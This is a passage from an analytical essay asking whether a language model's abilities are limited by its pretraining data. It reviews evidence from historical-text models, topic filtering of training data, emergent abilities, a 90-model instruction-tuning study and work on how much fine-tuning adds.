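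A harder version could distinguish between these explanations. If the encoding function multiplied each letter's number by 5 instead of adding 5, swapping one sign would not be enough to produce the decoding function. The decoding function would have to multiply by 21, because 5 × 21 = 105, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 26.

For this model, Python is roughly like the unfamiliar language that the linguist faces in Bonial and colleagues' example of "applying" knowledge. If a model worked out Python's rules from a few functions and then wrote quite different programs, that would be a serious problem for their thesis. The old-text models are still far from doing this.

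### Later facts in the old text

Levine and colleagues call historical models free of contamination by construction, but their filtering was imperfect. Some modern documents carry the wrong date, and old books may have modern introductions or footnotes. An earlier, 7-billion-weight version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-weight model has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

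Even a small amount of leaked text can matter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) recalls that GPT-2 learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. Leaked code probably doesn't explain talkie's Python results, because the models did little beyond what the examples in the prompt had already shown them. Leaks would be a more serious worry with a larger model that wrote longer programs.

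The leakage also seems limited. Levine and colleagues measured the probability talkie assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s.

They hoped to release a historical model comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but no historical model larger than talkie seems to have appeared since. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, of which talkie was the largest. Talkie scored 55.8% on a set of easier school science questions, while Luo and Shinnick's team's own model, with 7 billion weights and a cutoff of 1913, scored 43.3%. GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model trained on web text, scored 50.8%. A larger historical model could show whether the slow improvement at Python continues, and it would be better suited to attempts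 to make historical models rediscover later physics.

Gaps in pretraining data can also limit modern models. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. It compared the probabilities that several models gave to possible answers, and talkie's base model did best. Models trained mainly on recent text sometimes did worse than guessing, because they gave a higher probability to an answer in modern style than to the authentic one.

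### Adding software repair after pretraining

In the Python test, everything the model knew about programming came from the prompt. Later training can provide much more. A contributor to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ricdomolm, fine-tuned talkie and its web twin on 100,000 records of AI agents repairing software, then tested them on 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task asks a model to fix a reported fault in a real software project.

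ricdomolm reports in *talkie-1930-coder* that the 1930 model solved an average of 4.48% of tasks over five runs, or about 20 tasks. The companion page, *talkie-web-coder*, reports an average of 5.75% over three runs for the web twin, or about 26 tasks. The 1930 model solved 16 to 23 tasks per run, and the twin solved 23, 23 and 31, so two of the twin's three runs only equalled the 1930 model's best. Given this overlap and only one fine-tuned model of each kind, the true gap could be close to zero or about twice as large as the averages suggest.

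If the gap really is small, fine-tuning may have supplied nearly all the skill, so that it hardly mattered whether the pretraining data covered computers. Alternatively, both models may have been too weak for the difference to show. Scores for other models tested with the same simple agent program favour the second explanation. Olmedo (2025), in *mini-coder*, trained two small Qwen 3 models on 400,000 similar records.

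| Model | Weights | Software-repair records | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, text before 1931 | 13 billion | 100,000 | 4.48% |
| talkie's web twin | 13 billion | 100,000 | 5.75% |
| Qwen 3 4B Instruct | 4 billion | none added | 4.0% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 400,000 | 18.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B Instruct | 4 billion | 400,000 | 26.8% |

The smallest Qwen model has about an eighth of talkie's weights but solved roughly four times as large a share of the tasks. The extra records must account for some of that, but Qwen's developers had also pretrained it on far more text, including a lot of code. The web twin was pretrained on general web pages, which contain only a little code. Comparing the twins therefore shows the difference between no code and a little code, and is only weak evidence about the value of pretraining on a lot of code.

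Pretraining on code does not guarantee a high score either. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model built for programming, scores 9.0%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 74.2%, again with the same agent program. A model needs agent skills as well as programming skills, and training on the repair records develops both.

Even at 4.48%, the result is remarkable for a model with almost no text from after 1930 in its pretraining. It doesn't contradict the argument if "the data" means all the training data, because the repair records contain the task. But the argument's fourth step gives pretraining data the main role and later data only some added influence, whereas this model learned nearly everything about software from the later data. Olmedo's 400,000 records came to about 5.5 billion tokens, which suggests that talkie's 100,000 records were about half a percent the size of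 its pretraining data.

### Deleting one subject from modern text

A historical model lacks so much that its failures are hard to trace to a particular gap. Removing one subject from modern training data allows a cleaner comparison. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance*, removing text about biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some with the sensitive text and some without it.

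Their filter first searched each document for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 papers on the subject. The stronger version removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a trained classifier, which kept about half of them.

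The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what the models still knew, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others.

On that second version, the filtered models scored about the same as guessing. They did somewhat better on the multiple-choice questions, but still worse than the unfiltered model. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on other subjects, common sense or reading. Adding 16 other questions with their answers to the prompt helped little when the models had to rate each answer separately.

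The filtered models did well, however, when the prompt included an abstract containing the missing information. The researchers had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant abstract. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so this was mainly a test of reading. It shows that the models could use facts absent from their pretraining data when the task, answering a question about a passage, was familiar, as in the "winking at pringles" experiment.

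Whether a filtered model can catch up through later training depends on the filter and the test. In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical text made a filtered model as good as an unfiltered one at predicting such text. But O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still showed substantial resistance to relearning on knowledge tests after training on 300 million tokens of biology text.

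### Filtering by token and the effect of scale

Removing whole documents discards useful text along with the unwanted subject, and it misses short passages on that subject in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford instead removed individual tokens, aiming to keep medical knowledge out of their models while preserving knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

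Researchers tried two ways of filtering out medical tokens. Masking left the tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them. Removal also replaced them with a placeholder, so the model never saw them. In models with 521 million weights, filtering by token reduced ability in biology less than filtering by document did, for the same loss of medical ability.

The largest models trained with filtered data scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. On common health questions that required written answers, token filtering made correct answers about ten times less frequent. Filtering by document had a milder effect.

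Rathi and Radford also measured how much less computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At 1.8 billion weights, it would need about 7,000 times less than a model trained with token removal and about 30 times less than one trained with document filtering. Both factors grew with model size.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the error in predicting medical text falls with training computation C as A·C^(−a) for ordinary models and as B·C^(−b) for filtered ones. If C′ is the computation an ordinary model needs to match a filtered one, then

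C / C′ = (B / A)^(1/a) · C^(1 − b/a)

Rathi and Radford found that b was smaller than a, so filtered models improved more slowly and this ratio rises with C. If b were half of a, using 100 times as much computation would make the ratio ten times larger. When Rathi and Radford say that filtering becomes more effective with scale, they mean that the gap between filtered and ordinary models widens, though a larger filtered model still predicts medical text better than a smaller one as long as b is above zero.

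The exact figure of 7,000 is less certain than the direction of the effect, which appeared across the whole range of model sizes. The models covered about two orders of magnitude in computation, but a factor of 7,000 is nearly four, so the estimate appears to rely on extending the trend well below the smallest model.

### Missing facts and missing skills

The graded reading fits all of these experiments. Choosing between the absolute and cost readings is harder, because the filtering experiments mostly tested facts. A model that has never read which mutations a laboratory observed in a particular virus can't work them out from other text, just as a person couldn't, and examples about other viruses won't help. For facts of this kind, the absolute reading is close to true but much less interesting, because putting the fact in the prompt removes the limit.

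Skills are a better test, since a model might build a new one from parts it already has. Here the evidence favours the view that leaving a subject out makes skills in it harder to acquire, not impossible. Given examples and 100 attempts, models trained on old text wrote a few working Python programs of about one line, and larger models did better. After a fairly small amount of later training, on 100,000 worked examples, one of these models could repair some real software, though its success rate was below 5%.

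Levine and colleagues plotted Python scores against the computation used in training, with only a few examples in each prompt. Nobody seems to have shown how the score changes as the prompt grows from a few Python functions to several hundred, though that experiment would best separate the two readings. If the score kept rising, and the programs became less like the examples, the absolute reading would be very hard to defend. If it stayed flat even for much larger historical models, learning a missing skill from a prompt might be too difficult for the difference between the readings to matter in practice.

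## Can instruction-tuned models solve tasks that their base models cannot?

The second step of the argument is that an instruction-tuned model with no examples in its prompt succeeds and fails on much the same tasks as its base model with examples. The evidence for this came from a dispute about whether language models suddenly gain new abilities as they get larger.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Scores on a task that requires such an ability stay close to chance until models reach a certain size, then rise sharply. For example, the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, failed a test of understanding words in context when given one example. Its developers suspected the network's design was to blame, but Google's PaLM later passed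 the test with a similar design and 540 billion weights.

Many of these cases were few-shot tests of base models, so they involved in-context learning by definition. They attracted attention because the tasks were not explicitly part of pretraining, and because the success of larger models could not be predicted from the scores of smaller ones. Wei and colleagues' survey therefore raised the possibility that even larger models would gain abilities nobody had planned for.

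In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) offered a more modest explanation. They tested four families of models on 22 tasks (recounted in Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, 2025). Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. One exception tested recall of facts about Hinduism and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words, so neither required much reasoning.

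Instruction-tuned models can solve more tasks without examples than base models can. But according to Bonial and colleagues, who share a co-author with Lu's team, these were largely tasks that base models could solve when given examples. That finding came from about 1,000 experiments. Lu's team concluded that both kinds of model probably rely on the same mechanism, and that instruction tuning lets a request trigger in-context learning without examples. On this view, abilities seem to emerge because larger models are better at in-context learning.

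Some of the apparent suddenness may come from how researchers score answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 59%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many jumps disappear under measures that give partial credit.

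Berti and colleagues reply that partial credit can mislead in arithmetic, since 2724 differs from the correct answer 9724 by one digit but is off by 7,000. Jumps also appear in multiple-choice tests, where the model gives a single answer and the p⁵ explanation doesn't apply. How sudden the jumps are matters less here than the overlap Lu's team found between what tuned and base models can do.

### The 90-model study

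Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, examined this overlap more systematically. They wanted to explain why language models could answer college-level science questions yet fail tests that children pass. One such test involves spotting a social blunder, such as a guest saying they dislike apple pie when the host has just made one. Bonial and colleagues report that the best models tested in 2023 scored 0.4 on it, while children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82. If models depend on patterns in their pretraining data, a task's difficulty for people may be a poor guide to its difficulty for a model.

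The researchers did the instruction tuning themselves, so they knew which tasks each model had practised. All 90 tuned models came from three base models: Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, Llama-2 with 13 billion and Mistral with 7 billion. They tuned on rebuilt versions of 37 of the 62 datasets used in the paper that introduced instruction tuning. Each of the main models trained on 20,000 items, which took 8 to 14 hours on one graphics processor. Commercial models go through far more post-training.

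They compared five settings:

- the base model with no examples, as a control
- the base model with real examples of the task
- an ordinary instruction-tuned model with no examples
- a model tuned to write two examples of the task before answering
- the base model with examples written by that example-writing model

The researchers used the example-writing model to test the idea that instruction tuning helps a model supply its own context. If this is right, a tuned model should be able to write useful examples when given only a request. Its own answers are weak evidence that the examples are useful, because it could write them and then answer without using them. So the researchers also gave the examples to the base model.

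On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model scored 0.7% alone, 52.0% with the written examples and 58.2% with real ones. The example-writing model had not been tuned on GSM8K, but its examples evidently helped. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the example-writing model scored 79.5%, but the base model scored only 37.7% when given its examples, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The examples therefore did not contain what the example-writing model had gained from tuning on this task.

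The main comparison covered 21 tasks, including reading, inference, translation and summarising. For each pair of settings, the researchers calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists order the same items. If no scores are tied, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of tasks and dᵢ is the difference between task i's ranks in the two lists. A value of 1 means that both models have the same order of best to worst tasks, and a value near 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation between the tuned models and the base models given examples.

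The table shows some of the scores for Llama-2 13B, averaged over three tuning runs.

| Task | Practised in tuning? | Chance | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations (SocialIQA) | No | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | No | 25 | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
| Logical deduction | No | 20 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Understanding short stories | No | 50 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 50.2 |
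| Judging causes | No | 50 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 46.5 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | No | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| Matching answers to questions (QNLI) | Related tasks only | 50 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 61.7 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | Yes | 33 | 32.1 | 41.5 | 73.9 |

The first six tasks are GSM8K and five from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. When given examples, the base model could solve every one of these tasks that the tuned model solved, and it scored slightly higher on all six. Bigoulaeva and colleagues infer from this and the correlation that pretraining data limit both tuned and base models, and that the tuning data also have some influence on tuned models.

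On four kinds of task in its tuning data, the tuned model averaged about 34 points above chance, compared with 8 for the base model with examples. On three related tasks, the tuned model averaged 19 and the base model 14. On the six unrelated tasks, the tuned model averaged 9 and the base model 13. This fits the claim well, because the tuned model's advantage shrinks and then disappears as the tasks get further from its tuning data.

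The finding that tuned models "cannot solve" what base models cannot comes from only three of the six tasks (short stories, causes and shuffled objects), where neither model scored clearly above chance. "Solved" also overstates how well the models did on logical deduction, where both got more than seven in ten puzzles wrong. A typical puzzle describes five coloured books on a shelf through clues such as "The black book is to the left of the blue", and asks which book is leftmost.

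### How well the checks support the claim

The researchers then varied the prompts and the tuning data to see whether the correlation still held. For SocialIQA, they asked ChatGPT to rewrite the request in six increasingly convoluted ways, the last of which opens with "For your profound intellectual consideration and meticulous scrutiny". They reasoned that if the tuned model's scores fell differently from the base model's, the two might work in fundamentally different ways.

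They concluded that the correlation held, but the scores seem to support a difference between the two models. The base model's score, given examples, fell from 63.7% to 52.3% at the first rewriting. The tuned model stayed above 61% for the first two rewritings and scored 57.3% at the fifth, compared with 46.8% for the base model. This may only mean that instruction tuning makes a model better at understanding requests, which is its purpose. It doesn't show that the tuned model had a new ability to reason about social situations.

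When the prompts were translated into Scottish Gaelic, all five settings averaged between 33.3% and 34.4%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The tuned model had not learned from its English tuning data how to handle a language that is rare on the web. This result would be expected if pretraining set a shared limit. However, near-chance scores in every setting don't show that the settings failed for the same reason.

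A further check replaced informative field names such as "Premise" and "Hypothesis" with "Input 1" and "Input 2". If tuned models generalised better, the neutral names should have hurt them less. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that the change generally hurt both kinds of model, but the results are mixed. On a test of choosing a story's right ending, the base model with examples fell from 81.3% to 61.4%, while the example-writing model rose from 76.3% to 88.6%. The example-writing model also improved on GSM8K, where the base model got worse, but its scores fell on 11 of the 19 tasks. These figures come from a single tuning run, so they are not strong evidence for either side.

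The researchers also varied the tuning tasks. A model tuned only on text-generation tasks scored 37.6% on MNLI. Adding every kind of language-understanding task except inference raised the score to 51.2%. Adding MNLI as well raised it to 64.8%, while adding QNLI instead raised it to 56.5%. They say the trend is not statistically significant, probably because they examined so few target tasks. Its direction is unsurprising, since models usually do better on tasks similar to those they were trained on.

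The middle figure is harder to reconcile with the claim. The model that scored 51.2% was instruction-tuned without any inference tasks, yet it scored about ten points higher than the base model did with MNLI examples in its prompt.

### What the correlation can show

Rank correlation measures how similarly two models rank tasks by score and ignores how high the scores are. Suppose a base model scores 50%, 51%, 52% and 53% on four yes-or-no tests, and its tuned version scores 70%, 75%, 80% and 85% on them, in the same order. The correlation is 1, although the tuned model solves all four and the base model solves none. So a high correlation doesn't show that both models can solve the same tasks.

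The correlation could arise because some tasks are harder than others for any model of this size, and the published scores let us check this. Across all 21 tasks, the tuned Llama-2 13B's scores have a correlation of about 0.68 with those of its own base model with examples, and about 0.65 with those of Mistral's base model with examples. If the correlation reflected something that a tuned model inherits from its own base model, we would expect a clearer difference.

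The 21 tasks also use different measures, which could inflate the correlation. For example, translation scores are often low even for adequate translations, so translation will tend to rank near the bottom for every model. Leaving out the tasks without answer options and subtracting the chance score from the rest removes this problem. On the remaining 15 tasks, the tuned Llama's correlation is about 0.67 with its own base model and 0.74 with Mistral's. So the correlation is not explained by the mixture of measures, but there is again no sign that it is specific to models with the same pretraining.

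Both companies probably trained on much of the same web text, so their models could share a limit that comes from data. But the correlation could also arise because some tasks are hard for reasons other than being rare on the web. The comparisons of common and rare ciphers, or of addition in different bases, are better evidence because they hold difficulty roughly constant.

Model size could also limit both a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Berti and colleagues cite a comparison in which a model with 13 billion weights got 8% of three-digit additions right and one with 175 billion got 80%. These sizes match two of the GPT-3 models, all of which OpenAI trained on the same number of tokens from the same mixture of text. If the figures are for GPT-3, the smaller model's low score was not simply due to missing data.

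Tracking shuffled objects may be a similar case. The model must follow a series of swaps, each depending on the one before. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task with many sequential steps may need a network whose number of layers is at least proportional to the number of steps. Instruction tuning changes the weights but adds no layers. If the models had to answer without writing out the swaps, both the base and instruction-tuned versions could fail because the network was too shallow, however many such puzzles the pretraining text contained.

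### A task that only the tuned model solved

QNLI looks like a direct counterexample to the claim that tuned models can solve only the tasks their base models can. In this task, a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, so guessing would score 50%. The base model scored 51.3% with examples, while the tuned model, which was not tuned on QNLI, scored 61.7%. The tuned model scored at least 60% in all three tuning runs. The gap was larger for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, where the base model scored 52.3% and the tuned model 67.5%.

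Related inference tasks in the tuning data don't fully account for this. When the researchers removed every inference task, the tuned 13-billion-weight model still scored 66.3%. Practice at reading comprehension may have helped, because finding an answer in a passage is similar to judging whether a sentence contains one. That help would count as the "added influence" of the tuning data. But if the phrase covers improvements on tasks the model never practised, it is hard to say what result would show that tuning had gone beyond the limit.

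The base model might also have solved QNLI with a better prompt, in which case QNLI would no longer be a counterexample. In the many-shot experiments with Gemini, some tasks needed hundreds or thousands of examples, far more than the base models received here. But the same doubt applies to the three BIG-Bench tasks that both versions failed, because a failure with one short prompt is weak evidence that a model can't do the task at all.

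The scoring adds further uncertainty. For tasks normally scored by accuracy, a program matched the model's response to the most similar answer option. This helps when a correct answer has unexpected wording, but it can give strange results when the response contains something else. On CoPA, a test of choosing between two causes or effects, every setting scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and the base model with machine-written examples scored only 25.0%. Scores that low suggest a problem with the format or the matching rather than a lack of causal knowledge.

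Mistral is a clearer example, because its tuned version sometimes repeated all the answer options and marked its choice with an emoji, which made its responses hard to score. It got 1.9% on GSM8K, compared with 62.3% for its base model with examples and 53.3% for the example-writing Mistral. Bigoulaeva and colleagues left Mistral out of part of their analysis of the tuning tasks for this reason.

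They also acknowledge that some test questions may have been in the pretraining data, which are not public, and they did not check for this. Leaked questions would tend to raise both the base and tuned models' scores on the same tasks, which could strengthen the correlation even if the models had only memorised answers.

### Are base models a fair comparison?

Chan and colleagues argue that a base model's mistakes are not failed attempts at a right answer, and that a right answer can also be misleading. They say the first objection affects the 90-model study, among other work.

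To show this, they tested 13 base models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, on two kinds of simple logic prompt. An example of the first kind is "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," which implies that Sam made dinner. In the second kind, the middle sentence was "Sam made dinner" instead, which doesn't establish whether Ann had lunch. They made 7,600 prompts of each kind by varying the names and activities.

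Most of the models usually completed the first kind of prompt correctly and gave the invalid conclusion that Ann had lunch for the second. A model can produce both answers by choosing the name that has appeared only once and repeating the words that followed it, so it could score highly on the valid prompts without using any logic.

Chan and colleagues did not run these prompts on instruction-tuned models, so the experiment doesn't show that tuning fixes the mistake. But it does weaken an assumption in the argument's second step, because two models can succeed on the same task by different methods, in which case getting the same score is poor evidence that they have the same limit.

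Chan and colleagues agree that correct examples in the prompt could in principle steer a base model toward correct answers, but they argue that in practice the model may copy only the format of the examples or how often each label occurs. The random-label experiments support this concern, though later work found that larger models do use the labels themselves.

If their objection is right and the base model was not really attempting QNLI and MNLI, it may have had more ability than its scores suggest, and tuning may have revealed that ability without adding to it. This would help Bigoulaeva and colleagues explain the tuned model's advantage, but it would also undermine their use of the base model's failures to predict what the tuned model can't do.

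### The authors' replies

Bigoulaeva and colleagues anticipate the objection that tuned models often score much higher. They say that comparing scores directly would be unfair because the tuned model has seen thousands of training items and the base model only a few examples, so they looked for a correlation instead. This is a reasonable way to study whether the two models have similar strengths, but only the much smaller comparison on BIG-Bench and GSM8K addresses which tasks each model can solve.

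Their best reply to the MNLI result is that they never claimed pretraining was the only influence. Their account predicts large gains on practised tasks and small ones elsewhere, and the scores mostly follow this pattern. The example-writing model provides some independent support. On GSM8K and SocialIQA, the examples it wrote from a request brought the base model most of the way to the score it reached with real examples. This is easier to explain if tuning helps a model identify what the request calls for than if it teaches a separate way of solving each problem. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* defends the stronger view that instruction tuning adds no knowledge or skills.

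Using base models also has a practical advantage, because researchers can compare the two versions of a model even when a company keeps its pretraining data secret. Chan and colleagues accept that base-model scores often predict scores after post-training and are useful for tracking a model's development. But they worry that researchers can't tell from the scores whether a model is better at reasoning or at following instructions.

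The objection that the models are old is harder to answer. Llama-2 and the original Mistral date from 2023, and Berti and colleagues question whether Lu's earlier findings apply to newer systems. They note that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.4% on GSM8K, while the tuned Llama-2 13B scored 51.0% when given answer options. Bonial and colleagues would reply that high scores after post-training do not by themselves show a new kind of ability, because the training may have included similar tasks.

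That reply has some merit, since we can't tell from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score alone how much of the ability was already in its base model. But it also means that we can learn little from the 90-model study about the limits of newer models. They are far more capable than Llama-2 and have had much more post-training, and people outside the companies usually can't test their base models for comparison.

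Sun and Wang (2025), as described by Berti and colleagues, analyzed two sets of results from a public leaderboard, covering 1,186 and 4,569 models. Post-trained models differed significantly from models that were only pretrained, but the differences between kinds of post-training were not significant. These results are averages over many unrelated models, so they don't show whether any particular tuned model could solve a task that its base model could not solve with a good prompt.

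## How much does fine-tuning add to a pretrained model?

Two models can solve the same tasks even if one of them owes much of its score to later training. So comparing solved tasks, as Bigoulaeva and colleagues did with 90 tuned models, doesn't show how much the tuning contributed. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that training it to be a helpful assistant mainly teaches it which style and format to use. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

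### A thousand examples

If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts with good responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. Three-quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. The researchers wrote most of the rest themselves, in a uniform style.

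They then asked people to compare the model's responses with those of other systems on 300 prompts. The judges found its response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as the response from OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in 65%. The model also tended to beat one fine-tuned from the same base model on 52 times as many examples. On 20 prompts of a kind its examples did not cover, it did what the prompt asked 80% of the time.

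Many of the prompts asked for things like parenting advice or a travel plan. A base model's pretraining data contains plenty of both, and judges are likely to reward a clear and friendly answer, so this was a favourable test for the hypothesis.

Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, extends the claim to difficult reasoning. The evidence is s1-32B, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 hard questions with reasoning written out by a Google model. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, from 26.7% to 50.0%. About half the answers in the training examples were wrong, so the model probably learned how to set out its reasoning rather than much new mathematics. Yang concludes that pretraining limits what a model can do, because post-training can only elicit abilities the model gained in pretraining.

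Taken literally, the conclusion is close to a tautology, because nobody can elicit an ability that a model doesn't have. People dispute whether post-training can *teach* a new ability, and this experiment is weak evidence on that. The starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had already been instruction-tuned, so the 1,000 examples may have drawn on abilities from that stage. A model trained on 800,000 reasoning examples scored 72.6% on the same competition, and Yang leaves open whether 1,000 examples could match that score.

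Another chapter of the same thesis shows that later training can add facts. Yang started with the base version of Llama 3 8B and 265 obscure articles and stories. Training on the texts themselves made the model slightly worse at answering questions about them. Yang then had GPT-4 write 455 million tokens about how the people, places and ideas in each text were connected. Training on this material raised accuracy on four-option questions from 39.5% to 56.2%, without the texts in the prompt. Accuracy still rose steadily when a much weaker model wrote the material, so the improvement did not depend on GPT-4's knowledge.

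Yang calls this "continued pretraining", although it happened after the original pretraining. If any later training that adds knowledge counts as pretraining, no experiment could show a model exceeding the limit set by its pretraining.

### When more examples keep helping

The hypothesis implies that performance should level off after a few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on growing amounts of data. The tasks were school mathematics, programming, following instructions and answering questions that require two facts. Scores kept rising, roughly according to a power law:

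P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here P is the score, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 10, each doubling of the data would multiply the score by about 1.07. The law must eventually fail, since scores can't exceed 100%, but it had not clearly failed within the thousands of examples used.

They also fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The first scored 14.7% on the school mathematics test GSM8K and the second 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' responses, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24%. Preference judgments, which were the main evidence for the hypothesis, can evidently fail to reflect whether an answer is correct.

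The researchers had GPT-4o sort the remaining mistakes by type. Formatting mistakes had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning mistakes kept falling. This is good evidence against the idea that a handful of examples is enough. It is weaker evidence that the models acquired new abilities, because a model slowly getting better at using abilities it already had would produce the same curve. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this possibility.

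A further experiment used questions about 100 news events from after the model's pretraining cutoff, such as who the father is of the artist with Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023. With the event stated in the prompt, the base model answered 34% of these two-step questions correctly. A copy first fine-tuned on 2,700 questions about older facts answered 71% correctly. Some of that gap came from format, since fine-tuning on the LIMA examples alone raised the base model to 48%. The rest suggests that practice at combining facts carried over to facts the model had not seen in training.

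Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, concluded nearly the opposite, that instruction tuning adds neither knowledge nor skills. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes those weights and trains a small number of added ones. Models tuned with LoRA mostly chose the same next token as the base model would have, except near the start of each sentence. Their scores did not change significantly when the number of training examples rose from 1,000 to 326,000.

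Full fine-tuning changed the models' predictions much more than LoRA did, but it made their answers worse. A LoRA model tuned on 1,000 general examples beat a model fully tuned on 326,000 on factual accuracy and usefulness, as scored by GPT-4. It even beat a model fully tuned on 52,000 medical examples at answering medical questions. The fully tuned models had learned something from their examples, but it did more harm than good. Their false statements often borrowed words from similar items in the tuning data.

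These results conflict less with the power law than they seem to. Ghosh and colleagues used general instruction data and graded open-ended answers, while Raghavendra and colleagues trained on the task they were testing. Ghosh and colleagues also limit their conclusion to the open datasets of the time and warn against applying it to fine-tuning in general. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 7B did better than every model they tuned, and they attribute this to reinforcement learning or better data.

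Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accepts much of this view but rejects the word "superficial". The book compares a base model to a Formula 1 chassis, which a team can keep all season while making the car much faster. For example, a second round of post-training raised a small open model's average benchmark score from 35 to 48, with most of its pretraining unchanged.

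In an earlier essay, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and that it is often safer to assume the model encountered it in pretraining. Used as a rule of evidence, this assumption would credit pretraining with almost any success, though it may be sensible advice for developers. In the November 2026 edition of the book, Lambert expects the elicitation view to hold only for lighter post-training, because developers of leading models now spend so much computation on post-training.

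### Changing only the output layer

One way to settle how much of this training is superficial is to define the word and measure it. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, did this using a language model's last step. The earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and the output layer multiplies h by a matrix, W, to get a score for each possible next token. The researchers froze everything in the Llama 2 base model except this last step. They then trained a correction, ΔW, so that the new scores

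(W + ΔW) h

gave predictions as close as possible to those of Llama 2's chat version. Since the layers that relate tokens to each other stayed the same, they counted whatever the corrected model gained as superficial.

The corrected model did as well as the chat model on tests of harmful and toxic responses, but worse in mathematics. Among models with 7 billion weights, the base model scored 3.7% in mathematics, the corrected model 14.0% and the chat model 23.0%. Averaged over two model sizes, the correction recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in mathematics and nearly 80% of its gain in truthfulness.

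In one problem, a customer buys three kinds of pastry by the dozen. The base model added the three prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. The corrected model set out the steps properly and got $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat model gave the right total, $694. The new output layer apparently supplied the layout of a good solution, which made the multiplications possible, but it didn't make the final addition reliable.

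The other 42% of the gain in mathematics need not be new ability, since a model might need changes in its earlier layers merely to make better use of what it learned in pretraining. How much a layer's weights change is also a poor guide to how much that layer matters. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning alters a model's final layers most. Yet when they applied LoRA only to the middle layers, the model scored 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% when they applied it to every layer.

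### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how much information someone must add to a model for it to reach a given score. The information can take any form, so they don't have to decide what counts as style.

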